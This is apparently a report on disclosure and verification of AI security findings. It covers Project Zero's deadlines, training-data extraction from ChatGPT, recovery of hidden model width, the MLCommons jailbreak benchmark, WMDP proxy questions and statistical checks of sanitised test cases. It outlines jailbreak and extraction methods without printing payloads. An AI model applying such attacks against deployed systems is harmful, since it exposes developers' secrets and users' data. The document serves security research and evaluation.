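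| 77 | Project Zero publishes the details | Anyone can check the claim |

Under Project Zero's policy, a repair on day 83 would have moved publication to day 113. If the vendor had not repaired the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero published the details unless the vendor promised a repair within the next 14 days. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had 7 days instead of 90.

Google Project Zero publishes a flaw when its deadline passes, even if the vendor has not repaired it. In its answers to common questions, Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. With a deadline, vendors had repaired 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws in time as of July 2025, and the team published the other 95 without a repair. It argues that those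 95 helped attackers little, because a typical report describes only one part of a longer attack and anyone able to build the rest could find other flaws. This is the team's judgement of its own policy, and it predates the AI tools that have made the rest easier to build.

A deadline also matters for verification, because without one a vendor can delay outside checks indefinitely. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves timelines open-ended by default for flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Developers may welcome this, but readers can't know when or whether they will see the evidence.

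In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the notices address a delay in getting repairs to users. A chip maker may finish a repair long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers, and the notices let the phone makers know to expect one. The notices also publicly commit the team to a claim that it must back up by a known date. They don't reveal the content of the claim, but a hash commitment published with the notice could fix the report's content in advance.

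The trial has produced an unusually open record of how long repairs take. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from that year, with repair times from under a day to 101 days and a median of 42. The median for all reports will probably be higher, since another 44 were still open within their deadlines. Six more had passed the deadline without a repair, five of them concerning Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the date when the first user's device is known to have received the repair is listed as "Unknown".

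Published dates let outsiders check whether an organisation follows its own rules. For example, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten undisclosed findings that were already past Anthropic's stated 90-day window.

### Confirmation, and the test after the repair

A vendor's confirmation is good evidence because the vendor can inspect the product's internals and would usually prefer the flaw not to exist. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated 14 of the 22 flaws reported by Anthropic's researchers as high-severity. Readers therefore don't have to rely on Anthropic's own judgment of how serious those 14 were.

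A denial is harder to interpret, since a vendor may deny a real flaw to avoid the work. If a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't repair something, the team publishes the technical details with an assessment of the vendor's response, and others can decide who is right. Confirmations can also be too vague to help much. If the developer of system S announces only that it has "addressed the issue", it has not confirmed that S failed 30 of 100 attack cases. A useful confirmation would include the version and whether the developer got a similar failure rate.

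After the repair, someone runs the attack again. If it worked before and fails now, and nothing else has changed, the reported flaw was very probably the cause. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, turn this into a formal rule:

D = V ∧ ¬N ∧ ¬F

Here V means that the test reports a problem on the vulnerable version, N that it reports one for a matched harmless input, and F that it still reports one on the repaired version. The finding passes (D) only if V is true and N and F are false. A test that also reacts to harmless inputs or to the repaired version may be detecting something other than the reported flaw. Syed and Khan want separate organisations to run the comparison independently.

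The re-test also catches bad repairs. Project Zero recalls several occasions when a first patch was incomplete or introduced a new flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, saw so many ineffective patches that it changed its deadlines to discourage them. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that vendors normally had 120 days to repair a flaw, but now had only 30 to 90, depending on its severity, if an earlier patch had failed to fix it.

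For a language model, one failed attack after the repair proves little, because the model's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose S failed 30 of 100 cases before the repair and none afterwards. If S still had a 3% chance of failing each case, it would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97^100), so the re-test shows a large improvement but can't rule out a small remaining weakness. The developer may also have trained S on the cases in the private report. To check for this, a careful researcher would report 70 cases and keep 30 back for the re-test. If S then passed the 70 but still failed as many of the 30 as before, the developer would have repaired only the reported cases.

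### Two findings about commercial models

Researchers have already applied this schedule to commercial AI models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to output passages of its training data verbatim. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing on 28 November. They kept the attack private for 140 days in total, including the 50 days before they told OpenAI.

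OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers could not compare ChatGPT's output with it directly. Instead they combined several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched that for the output. They counted a passage as copied only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. To check whether such matches could be coincidental, they compared training collections with news articles written later and found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. They recovered more than 10,000 examples from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees, and could establish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation.

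The embargo did not keep the odd behaviour entirely secret. In early August, before OpenAI had received the report, several other people came across it and at least one posted about it publicly. They didn't realise that the text came from training data.

Checks after publication were inconclusive. CPO Magazine reported that journalists who tried the attack got different output or found the model working normally, while a reporter suggested in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* that it still had some effect on a copy in Microsoft's cloud. Someone who doubts a finding about ordinary software can install the old version and try the attack, but the vulnerable version of a hosted model may disappear just as the details become public.

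It was also unclear whether OpenAI had repaired the underlying vulnerability. The researchers' post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes patching an exploit (one way of attacking) from repairing the vulnerability behind it. Security Affairs reports their view that OpenAI had only patched the exploit. The company had blocked a particular kind of request, but the model still held the memorised text, so another attack might extract it.

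In the second case, the researchers never published one of the numbers they found. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary paid access to some commercial models was enough to recover part of their internal structure. Among other things, the researchers measured a model's width, which is how many numbers it uses internally to represent each point in a text. Companies often keep the width secret because it gives an idea of the model's overall size.

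The researchers obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting anything from its models, confirmed with the company that the method worked, and then deleted the data. They published the widths of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 and 2,048, which had each cost less than $20 to attack. They also measured the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and OpenAI confirmed the figure, but the researchers left it out of the paper. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

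Readers can check the method, though not the missing number. The researchers had tested it on six open models whose widths are public, and for five of them the result was right or off by one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768. They traced the difference to the model, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

A public method that works on public models, and confirmation from OpenAI, the only company that knows the answer, therefore provide strong support for the unpublished width. The deleted data can't be re-scored, though, and outsiders can't repeat the original measurement because the interfaces have changed. This kind of confirmation is also less suited to attack success rates. OpenAI could look up its model's width, but to find how often attacks on its model succeed, a developer would have to run its own test, which involves choices about cases, runs and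 scoring.

### Where AI flaws fit the scheme badly

The disclosure schedule assumes that someone is responsible for the flaw and can remove it. Carlini, in *Why I attack*, places security flaws on a spectrum from easily patched to hard to resolve. At the easy end is a faulty web server, which its operators can repair without users having to do anything. A model that has memorised private text is much harder to fix, since a filter blocks only the requests it recognises and removing the text may require retraining.

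Many AI weaknesses also need repairs from several companies, and altered copies of open models may have nobody responsible for repairing them, so the finder has to decide whom to tell. Project Zero normally sends a report only to the vendor responsible for the repair. It says sharing reports more widely has increased the risk of leaks and slowed repairs. Carlini and colleagues instead reported their attack on commercial models to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and to several that were not, in case a variant worked there. Telling more companies makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 98% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that ten recipients all keep it is only 82%. But if the researcher tells only one company, publication exposes the customers of the others.

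In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argued more broadly against borrowing the norms of software security. They argued that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have learned the information anyway, how many people will work on a defence, and whether an effective defence exists and can spread. Ordinary software flaws are usually fixable, because a vendor can write a patch and send it to everyone. Misuse of AI is often harder to fix. For example, someone who uses a model to produce convincing lies is partly exploiting how people judge what they read, which a vendor can't patch.

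Their argument is about publishing AI research in general, and it applies to some security findings more than others. A jailbreak of a hosted model is fairly close to an ordinary software flaw, since one company can at least block the known attack. A finding that a model can break into networks is much less like one. The model's developer can restrict access, but the defence also depends on thousands of organisations that run networks and had no part in the private report, so it makes little sense to wait 90 days for a single vendor to fix the problem.

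Longpre, Klyman and colleagues accept more of the software tradition but want to adapt it. Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes that researchers submit AI flaw reports in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for good-faith testers. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

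The legal protection matters because a company's terms of use may forbid what a security test involves. A researcher who tries to make a model misbehave can lose their account or face legal action, and that threat may deter the outsiders most likely to report unwelcome results. The Nasr and Carlini teams included staff of large laboratories and universities, and a lone researcher would have had far less support. The shared system addresses the problem of several owners, but it would be an attractive target because it would hold attacks on unrepaired flaws in one place. None of these proposals would produce a repair for a flaw that doesn't have one.

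A standard form would also help with verification. For system S, it could require the version, settings, number of runs and scoring rule from the start, so that the developer could try to reproduce the finding and later readers could see what the developer had confirmed.

AI systems now also find software flaws, which complicates delayed publication in another way. In October 2026, PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, received repairs for two flaws connected with PHP2Shell, a project whose researchers had used AI. Amazon's cloud business reported attempts to exploit flaws before they were publicly disclosed, but was unsure whether the attempts had worked on real systems. Syed and Khan use the episode to illustrate their framework, FedTrust-CVDv2. It addresses the problem that AI can produce plausible reports faster than people can check them, so someone may approve one version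 of a report while a different one is sent out.

In the framework, each report comes with a hashed bundle of evidence. A human approves a particular action, such as notifying the vendor or publishing an advisory, for that exact bundle, text and list of recipients, and the approval expires on a set date. If the evidence, text or recipients change, the approval lapses. An AI system can't sign as a human, and two agents run by one organisation don't count as independent checks. A private report to a vendor may go ahead on credible but incomplete evidence, while publication can require more.

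Syed and Khan tested their program on 675 constructed cases. It accepted all 25 valid ones and rejected all 650 invalid ones. When they removed one safeguard at a time, the program accepted between 25 and 75 invalid cases. These results show that the program enforces its designers' rules, but not that the rules would speed up repairs or prevent attacks. PHP's maintainers did not use the framework. The framework's most practical idea is to separate three claims: that researchers found a flaw with AI, that someone tried to exploit it, and that someone succeeded. The first two were reported for PHP2Shell, but they don't establish that an attack succeeded or that the attackers used AI.

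### What delay buys

An embargo is useful only if the vendor repairs the flaw before attackers learn of it. The evidence that pressure speeds up repairs is fairly good. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) analysed public records of software flaws and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero also saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years and another double the frequency of its security updates. These findings favour a firm deadline over an open-ended promise, but they come mostly from a period when people found flaws one at a time.

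Vendors now face many more reports. Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. A deadline can make a vendor fix one flaw faster, but it doesn't add maintainers. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that by 2 November 2026, Anthropic knew of repairs for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had disclosed to open-source projects, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

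Delay also protects users less if someone else is likely to find the same flaw. If the chance that an attacker discovers it independently is 5% each month, the chance over a three-month embargo is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance rises to 66%. Nobody has measured the true rates, because attackers don't announce what they find. The nearest evidence comes from people who report flaws openly. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's reward programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that increase may reflect a larger number of reports overall, so rediscovery hasn't necessarily become 15 times as likely.

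Once a patch is public, attackers can compare it with the old code and work out what it repairs. Kevin Jones, the security chief of the drug company Bayer, said that companies used to allow themselves seven to ten days to test a patch and install it widely. He said vendors now put the time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw at six hours and 40 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* reports this figure second-hand and doesn't describe which flaws the vendors counted. The figure probably covers only flaws that were exploited, and many never are.

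One experiment suggests that attackers could reconstruct many exploits from public records of flaws. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built CVE-Genie, a group of AI agents that starts from an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* reports that, with models available in 2025, the agents produced a working exploit for 428 of 841 flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The exploits worked in a rebuilt test environment, which is easier to attack than a defended system.

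Later reports suggest that the work has become quicker. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that the assumptions behind the 90-day window no longer hold. The half-hour figure comes from one practitioner's account, so it is weaker evidence than a test on 841 flaws, and it doesn't show how often the conversion fails.

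If AI can rebuild an exploit from a public advisory for a few dollars, outsiders can use AI to check whether the finding is true. The finder could then withhold the payload and still let others replicate the result. But withholding it would protect users less, because attackers could also rebuild the exploit for the same price.

This evidence is about conventional software, where an agent can install the old version and test its exploit on it. Someone trying to rebuild a jailbreak from a short description often can't get the old model, but they can try variants on the repaired version or on other models, and a description of the weakness may be enough to guide them.

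### Should the embargo end at repair or at adoption?

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days from its disclosure policy. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor. This period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team will still record whether a flaw has been repaired, but a repair will no longer affect the publication date.

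Its main argument is that a patch reveals the flaw. Project Zero now assumes that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that assumption, the extra 30 days kept information only from defenders and gave users a false sense of safety. A fixed date also avoids having to decide what counts as repaired, which the team found increasingly hard, particularly when a vendor temporarily switches off the faulty part of a product instead of patching it.

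Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change to its disclosure deadline would expose flaws they hadn't yet repaired. They also feared having to handle its reports before more serious ones, and warned that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. In response, the team phased in the change. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys was more sympathetic to the change. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, he answered the vendors' complaint by saying that the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline".

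The team's own tracker suggests the new deadlines will be hard to meet. Vendors had repaired the flaws in 36 of its 57 closed reports within 60 days, and in only 19 within 30. Unless repairs speed up, a 30-day rule would mean publishing most of these flaws before a patch existed. Attackers would have no patch to study, so they would learn something new from the published details.

Other organisations still allow time for users to install a patch before publishing details. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, from January 2027 Anthropic will give vendors 30 days to repair serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, but will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Google's reward programme for outside researchers will also wait at least 30 days after a repair before automatically publishing the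 reports that earned the highest rewards, with sensitive content removed. Google's security team and its reward programme will therefore treat the period after a patch differently.

The disagreement is about how much the published details help an attacker who already has the patch. They may add almost nothing for a skilled attacker with good AI tools. But CVE-Genie's failures suggest that for many flaws the details still save some attackers real work, and a complete exploit saves more than a written explanation. A finder can therefore publish in stages, announcing that the flaw exists soon after reporting it, releasing an explanation and instructions for defenders when the repair appears, and releasing a working exploit later or never. Each stage lets readers check a little more of the finding.

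Waiting to publish until a repair is widely adopted gives no usable date if nobody measures adoption. Project Zero didn't know when a repair first reached a user for 46 of its 57 closed reports. Even an installed patch may not be in effect. Syed and Khan point out that a server can keep running the old PHP process after its operator installs the new version. A rule that waits for adoption therefore needs a fixed deadline, or the slowest users would determine when everyone else can see the evidence.

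How long the finder should wait before publishing depends on who runs the AI model. If one company hosts it, a repair reaches every customer once the company deploys it everywhere, including on partners' servers. The finder can then publish soon after a successful re-test, if the attack doesn't carry over to other models. If the model's weights are downloadable, some users will never adopt the repair, but a delay can give organisations that use the model time to add filters or move to another version. After that, waiting longer adds little protection, and the finder has to decide whether to publish the payload at all.

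## Sanitised cases: keeping the tested property and leaving out the payload

A researcher who decides never to publish a payload can still publish a sanitised case that keeps the tested property, for the public to run or read. If the laboratory rewrote its 100 attack cases for system S this way, anyone could run the new versions on S or another model without applying for access or waiting for a repair.

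Sanitised cases must give the same verdict as the originals on the systems that readers care about, while adding little to what an attacker could already do. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Meeting both is difficult because the wording that makes an attack work is often the same wording that makes the case a good test.

Judging whether a case "adds little" requires a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed one in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the forum's draft, which scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A capability gain of zero means that the attacker could do as well with existing models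 or tools. The draft rates jailbreaks used for cyberattacks, but an evaluator could apply the same test to a sanitised case. A case that would help attackers in 2026 may offer them nothing new by 2028. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

### Six ways to leave out the payload

An evaluator can replace the dangerous goal with a harmless one, such as telling a model to keep the word "marmalade" secret and then trying to make the model reveal it. The word is useless to an attacker, but the test still shows whether the model follows its instructions under attack. The secret-key tests by Evertz and colleagues followed this pattern. The harmless goal makes the output safe to publish, but the attack prompt may still be dangerous. In a jailbreak, the prompt is often the payload, since the same wording may work with many goals. Changing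 the goal may also change the result, because developers train models to refuse particular subjects, and a model that reliably withholds weapons information may still reveal a codeword.

For hacking tests, the evaluator can build a substitute target. Suppose an agent broke into a real company's booking system because its login page accepted expired passwords. The evaluator could instead publish a small booking site, written for an imaginary library, that makes the same mistake. Instructions for breaking into the library's site don't target anyone real, although they still teach the technique if many other sites share the flaw. A small site is also usually easier to search than a real one, so an agent may succeed on the copy after failing on the original. The researchers who redesigned harmless proteins instead of toxins took the same approach in biology.

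The evaluator can also leave out the case and describe only how that kind of attack works. A report might state that S obeys instructions hidden in a document that a user asks it to summarise, without printing the document. Other developers would then know what to look for and could write their own cases. MLCommons (2026), the benchmarking consortium, has published a classification of jailbreaks by how they work. Nobody can run a description, so it can't be used to confirm a failure rate, and a very detailed one may let an attacker rebuild the payload with AI.

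Pooled results don't show which case or system failed. A laboratory could report that an attack succeeded in 25% of attempts across eight models without identifying the weakest. But that figure could mean that every model fails a quarter of the time, or that two always fail and six never do.

An anonymised incident report keeps the sequence of events but replaces names with labels. For example, "A retailer's chatbot sent one customer's order history to another" describes what went wrong without identifying the retailer or its software. But readers can't ask the retailer whether it happened, and other details may still identify it.

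Proxy questions test knowledge closely related to the dangerous knowledge. For example, an examiner who wanted to know whether people could bake a wedding cake, but couldn't discuss the recipe, could ask what baking powder does and how to stop a tall cake from collapsing. People who can't answer either question almost certainly can't bake the cake, though answering both doesn't prove that they can.

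### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

In October 2026, MLCommons released a benchmark that combines several of these methods. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight language models gave unsafe responses with and without jailbreaks. All eight have downloadable weights; three have at most 31 billion parameters, and five are larger. The team ranked eligible models by recent downloads and chose from the top, taking at most one per company in each size class. It excluded models that run only on their makers' servers, partly to control who kept copies of the prompts.

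The test began with 264 seed prompts, which are plain requests for harmful content, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. To choose them, the team ran a public set of about 12,000 requests on 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. Within each category, it ranked these requests by how many models had responded safely, and two people chose 24 from the top 75. This favours requests that can draw out a harmful answer but that most models handle safely, which leaves room for a jailbreak to make a difference. The seeds are therefore not a random sample of harmful requests, and the results don't estimate how often these models give unsafe answers in ordinary use.

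The team sent every seed to every model, both in plain form and transformed with jailbreaks. It took twelve jailbreaks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and invented none. It reports results for only eleven because of a limitation in the automatic judge, a group of language models that scored the responses.

The judge classed 11.08% of responses to the plain requests as unsafe, and 18.65% of responses to the transformed ones. MLCommons calls the loss of safe responses the resilience gap:

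resilience gap = safe responses to plain requests − safe responses under attack = 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points.

The gap varied widely by subject. Unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. With 24 seeds and eight models, 1.56% is only three responses out of 192. If the subject can change an attack's effect this much, an evaluator who substitutes a harmless goal can't assume the verdict will stay the same.

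The rate of unsafe responses also varied with the type of attack. MLCommons's classification divides jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and the benchmark reports average results for the categories. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with between 12.0% and 14.9% for four other categories. A developer can use these figures to decide which defences to examine first without seeing any of the prompts.

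#### What MLCommons released

| Part of the finding | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers | Held back until MLCommons can state margins of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Overall grade and resilience gap for each named model; results by subject and by attack category, pooled across models | All prompts and responses | Each model's results by subject and by attack category |
| Attacks | The classification, and how the team chose and tested attacks | The attacks' identities, the seeds used with each, the transformed prompts and the code | – |
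| Scoring | The stages of judging, the scoring rubric, the rules for an unsafe verdict and the judge's error rates | The models and prompts that make up the judge, its thresholds, the human ratings and the scoring records | – |

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results without naming the systems. Version 1.0 names them, so readers can download the same models.

The results in the last column would be most useful to an attacker, because they would show which kind of attack works best on which model. MLCommons also had doubts about their accuracy. It adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error, which it can't yet calculate properly. The judge gives a verdict without a confidence level, and each model received only 24 plain requests on each subject. If a model answered 3 of the 24 unsafely, the 95% confidence interval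 for its rate of unsafe answers would run from about 3% to 32%, before allowing for the judge's mistakes.

Some results will remain unpublished even with better statistics. MLCommons treated each disclosure decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm that could follow. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each model in future releases, after child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such crimes.

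#### What readers can check

The overall gap was 7.57 points, but it differed greatly between small and large models. The three smaller models averaged about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5 points, so the jailbreaks had almost no net effect on them. Readers can work this out because MLCommons published an overall result for each model, but they can't tell whether the same pattern holds for weapons requests.

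Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbroken requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues can't say why. The models may have failed to understand the jailbroken requests, the judge may have failed to understand the answers, or the models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused. A sanitised case could help separate these explanations. If a model refuses a jailbreak that contains a harmless request, it is probably reacting to the jailbreak's form rather than to the request itself. MLCommons says it may test these two causes of refusal separately in future.

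The judge's published error rates can't apply unchanged to the benchmark. On responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark responses even if all of them had been safe, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. Perhaps the labelled responses were harder to judge. The labels also have limits, since nine people rated the first 40 responses but only one person rated each of the other 819. Finding the judge's true error rate in the benchmark would require re-scoring a sample of the benchmark's stored responses.

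MLCommons has kept those responses and says that authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence under controlled conditions. It reports that one member organisation has so far reviewed the attack implementations. The paper doesn't name the organisation or give its conclusions. The review could have caught a badly implemented attack, but checking attack code doesn't settle the question about the judge. A consortium member is also less independent than an outside evaluator.

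The team disclosed one mistake that a reader of the public material could not have found. It later noticed that one of the eight models it tested had also helped write the prompts for one of the attacks. That model's resilience gap may therefore be too large, but the team calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

Outsiders can attempt a replication without permission, because the seeds come from a public set, the attacks come from existing sources and the models are downloadable. But they would probably choose different attacks or settings. The MLCommons team used the settings that worked best in its trials, and even so it sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates that the attacks' inventors had reported. Keeping the attacks' identities secret gives limited protection against a determined attacker, who can search the same literature but would still have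 to find the best settings. The secrecy does more to stop developers from training against the test.

### Nonpublic vulnerabilities: tables without the tests

Another study from October 2026, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), dealt with flaws that would have been dangerous to describe at all. It compared how well AI agents exploit software flaws with how well they repair them. The researchers built five test environments around nonpublic tasks so that the agents could not look up the solutions. Four concern flaws that the researchers had investigated, including some that they had reported privately and that remained unrepaired. The fifth uses a variant of a communication protocol that they created for the test.

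In each environment, an agent submitted either an attack or a repair, and a fixed program scored it from 0 to 1. A successful repair also had to keep the software working. The averages below cover seven combinations of a model and the software that ran it.

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
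| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The two scores are based on different criteria, so the size of each difference means less than its direction.

The paper doesn't name the software or the types of flaw, which it labels "Group 1" to "Group 4". The researchers released anonymised outcomes and the analysis scripts, so readers can rebuild the tables and catch calculation errors. They withheld the source code, attack instructions, patches, agent logs, private test inputs and detailed scoring rules, so readers can't re-run a test or re-score a patch.

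The repair score of zero in environment C may mean that no agent repaired the flaw, or that the scoring program rejected a sound repair. The released data would contain the same zeros in either case. The researchers examined their scoring for one selected task by running 41 checks on several versions of the software. Three security checks correctly failed the vulnerable version and passed a candidate repair. Seven checks passed a version that no longer worked, although a separate control rejected it. The researchers don't claim that these results validate the whole set of checks.

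They invite others to request controlled access to the environments and say they will help with a full reproduction, subject to coordinated disclosure. The anonymity should therefore matter less once vendors have fixed the flaws.

The study also found that after the original attack stopped working on a piece of software, at least one other attack still succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 17.6%. Any public test built around a single attack, including a sanitised case, could therefore pass software that remains open to another. The intervals are not independent and include unfinished repairs, so 17.6% isn't the failure rate of finished patches.

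### WMDP: questions near the dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known set of proxy questions, which has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. At the time, developers mostly tested for dangerous knowledge in private, and the researchers wanted a test that anyone could use. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

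Specialists wrote questions about three kinds of knowledge related to the dangerous knowledge: precursors that a person would learn on the way to it, neighbouring subjects, and components that are not a weapon on their own. The team removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls.

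Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. WMDP is therefore better for supporting a claim that a model is safe than a claim that it is dangerous, provided that the public questions track the sensitive ones.

The researchers could test that assumption because they had kept 122 sensitive biology questions removed from the public set. They gave these to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after unlearning, which is further training to remove selected knowledge. Unlearning reduced Zephyr's score on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Both models' scores on the private questions were similar to their public scores, before and after unlearning.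 The researchers concluded that the public set was a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

This comparison is useful evidence, particularly because scores on the private questions fell too. But it covers only two models from several years ago and one subject out of three. With 122 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The public and private sets also contain different questions, so similar averages can't show whether a particular public question gives the same verdict as the sensitive question it stands in for.

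Researchers still use WMDP, mostly to test unlearning. *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668 questions, 489 fewer than the original paper, so the public set has changed and researchers need to report which version they used with each score. WMDP also comes with a collection of texts for models to unlearn, but these may not contain all the knowledge behind the questions. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts for distinctive words from the correct answers. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model that has unlearned the texts may therefore still answer many of the questions from other knowledge, so a high score afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that the unlearning failed.

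### Testing the sanitised cases against the originals

A direct check would be to run each original case and its sanitised version on the same system and compare the verdicts. Suppose the laboratory writes a sanitised version of each of its 100 cases, and someone with access to both sets runs them on a new version of system S. In this invented example, the results are as follows.

| | S fails the sanitised case | S resists the sanitised case | Total |
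|---|---|---|---|
| S fails the original | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| S resists the original | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Total | 43 | 57 | 100 |

S fails 52% of the originals and 43% of the sanitised cases. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the tester needs only the 15 pairs with different verdicts. The other 85 pairs give no information about which set is harder for S. If the two sets were equally hard, each of the 15 disagreements would be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, measures how far the split departs from an even one. Without a continuity correction (a small adjustment that some statisticians apply to small samples), it gives

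χ² = (12 − 3)² / (12 + 3) = 81 / 15 = 5.4, and p ≈ 0.02.

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 50, so the sanitised set very probably understates the weakness. An exact calculation, which is more reliable with so few disagreements, gives p ≈ 0.035 and supports the same conclusion. The estimated shortfall is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 16. Heldt and colleagues used the same kind of paired analysis to compare attack and repair on 209 publicly disclosed flaws.

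A non-significant result would not prove that the two sets are equivalent. Suppose 12 cases failed only in the original form and 12 failed only in the sanitised form. The failure rates would match and McNemar's test would show no difference, but the sanitised set would give the wrong verdict on 24 cases. The set might still be useful for estimating the overall failure rate, but not for identifying which weaknesses a developer should repair. The evaluator should therefore decide before testing how large a difference in rates and how many individual disagreements would be acceptable.

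S's behaviour varies from run to run, so some disagreements would occur even if the rewriting had changed nothing important. Running the originals twice would show how many to expect. If those two runs disagreed on about 15 cases, random variation could account for the number of disagreements in the table, but it wouldn't explain why 12 of them went one way and only 3 the other.

The result applies only to the version of S that was tested. Another model might refuse the originals because they are dangerous but fail the harmless versions, so the sanitised set would overstate that model's weakness. If the developer trained S on the published sanitised cases, its failure rate on them might drop to 5% while its rate on the originals stayed at 52%. The tester would need to repeat the comparison on each important model and after major updates.

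The public can't do any of this, because they have only the sanitised cases and nothing to compare the 43% failure rate with. The laboratory has both sets, but it wrote the sanitised cases and may want them to look adequate. An independent evaluator with controlled access to the originals would be more convincing. The evaluator could publish the four counts in the table, the version and settings of S, and the scoring rule, none of which would reveal the payload. Readers could then repeat the calculation and decide how much weight to give the public test.

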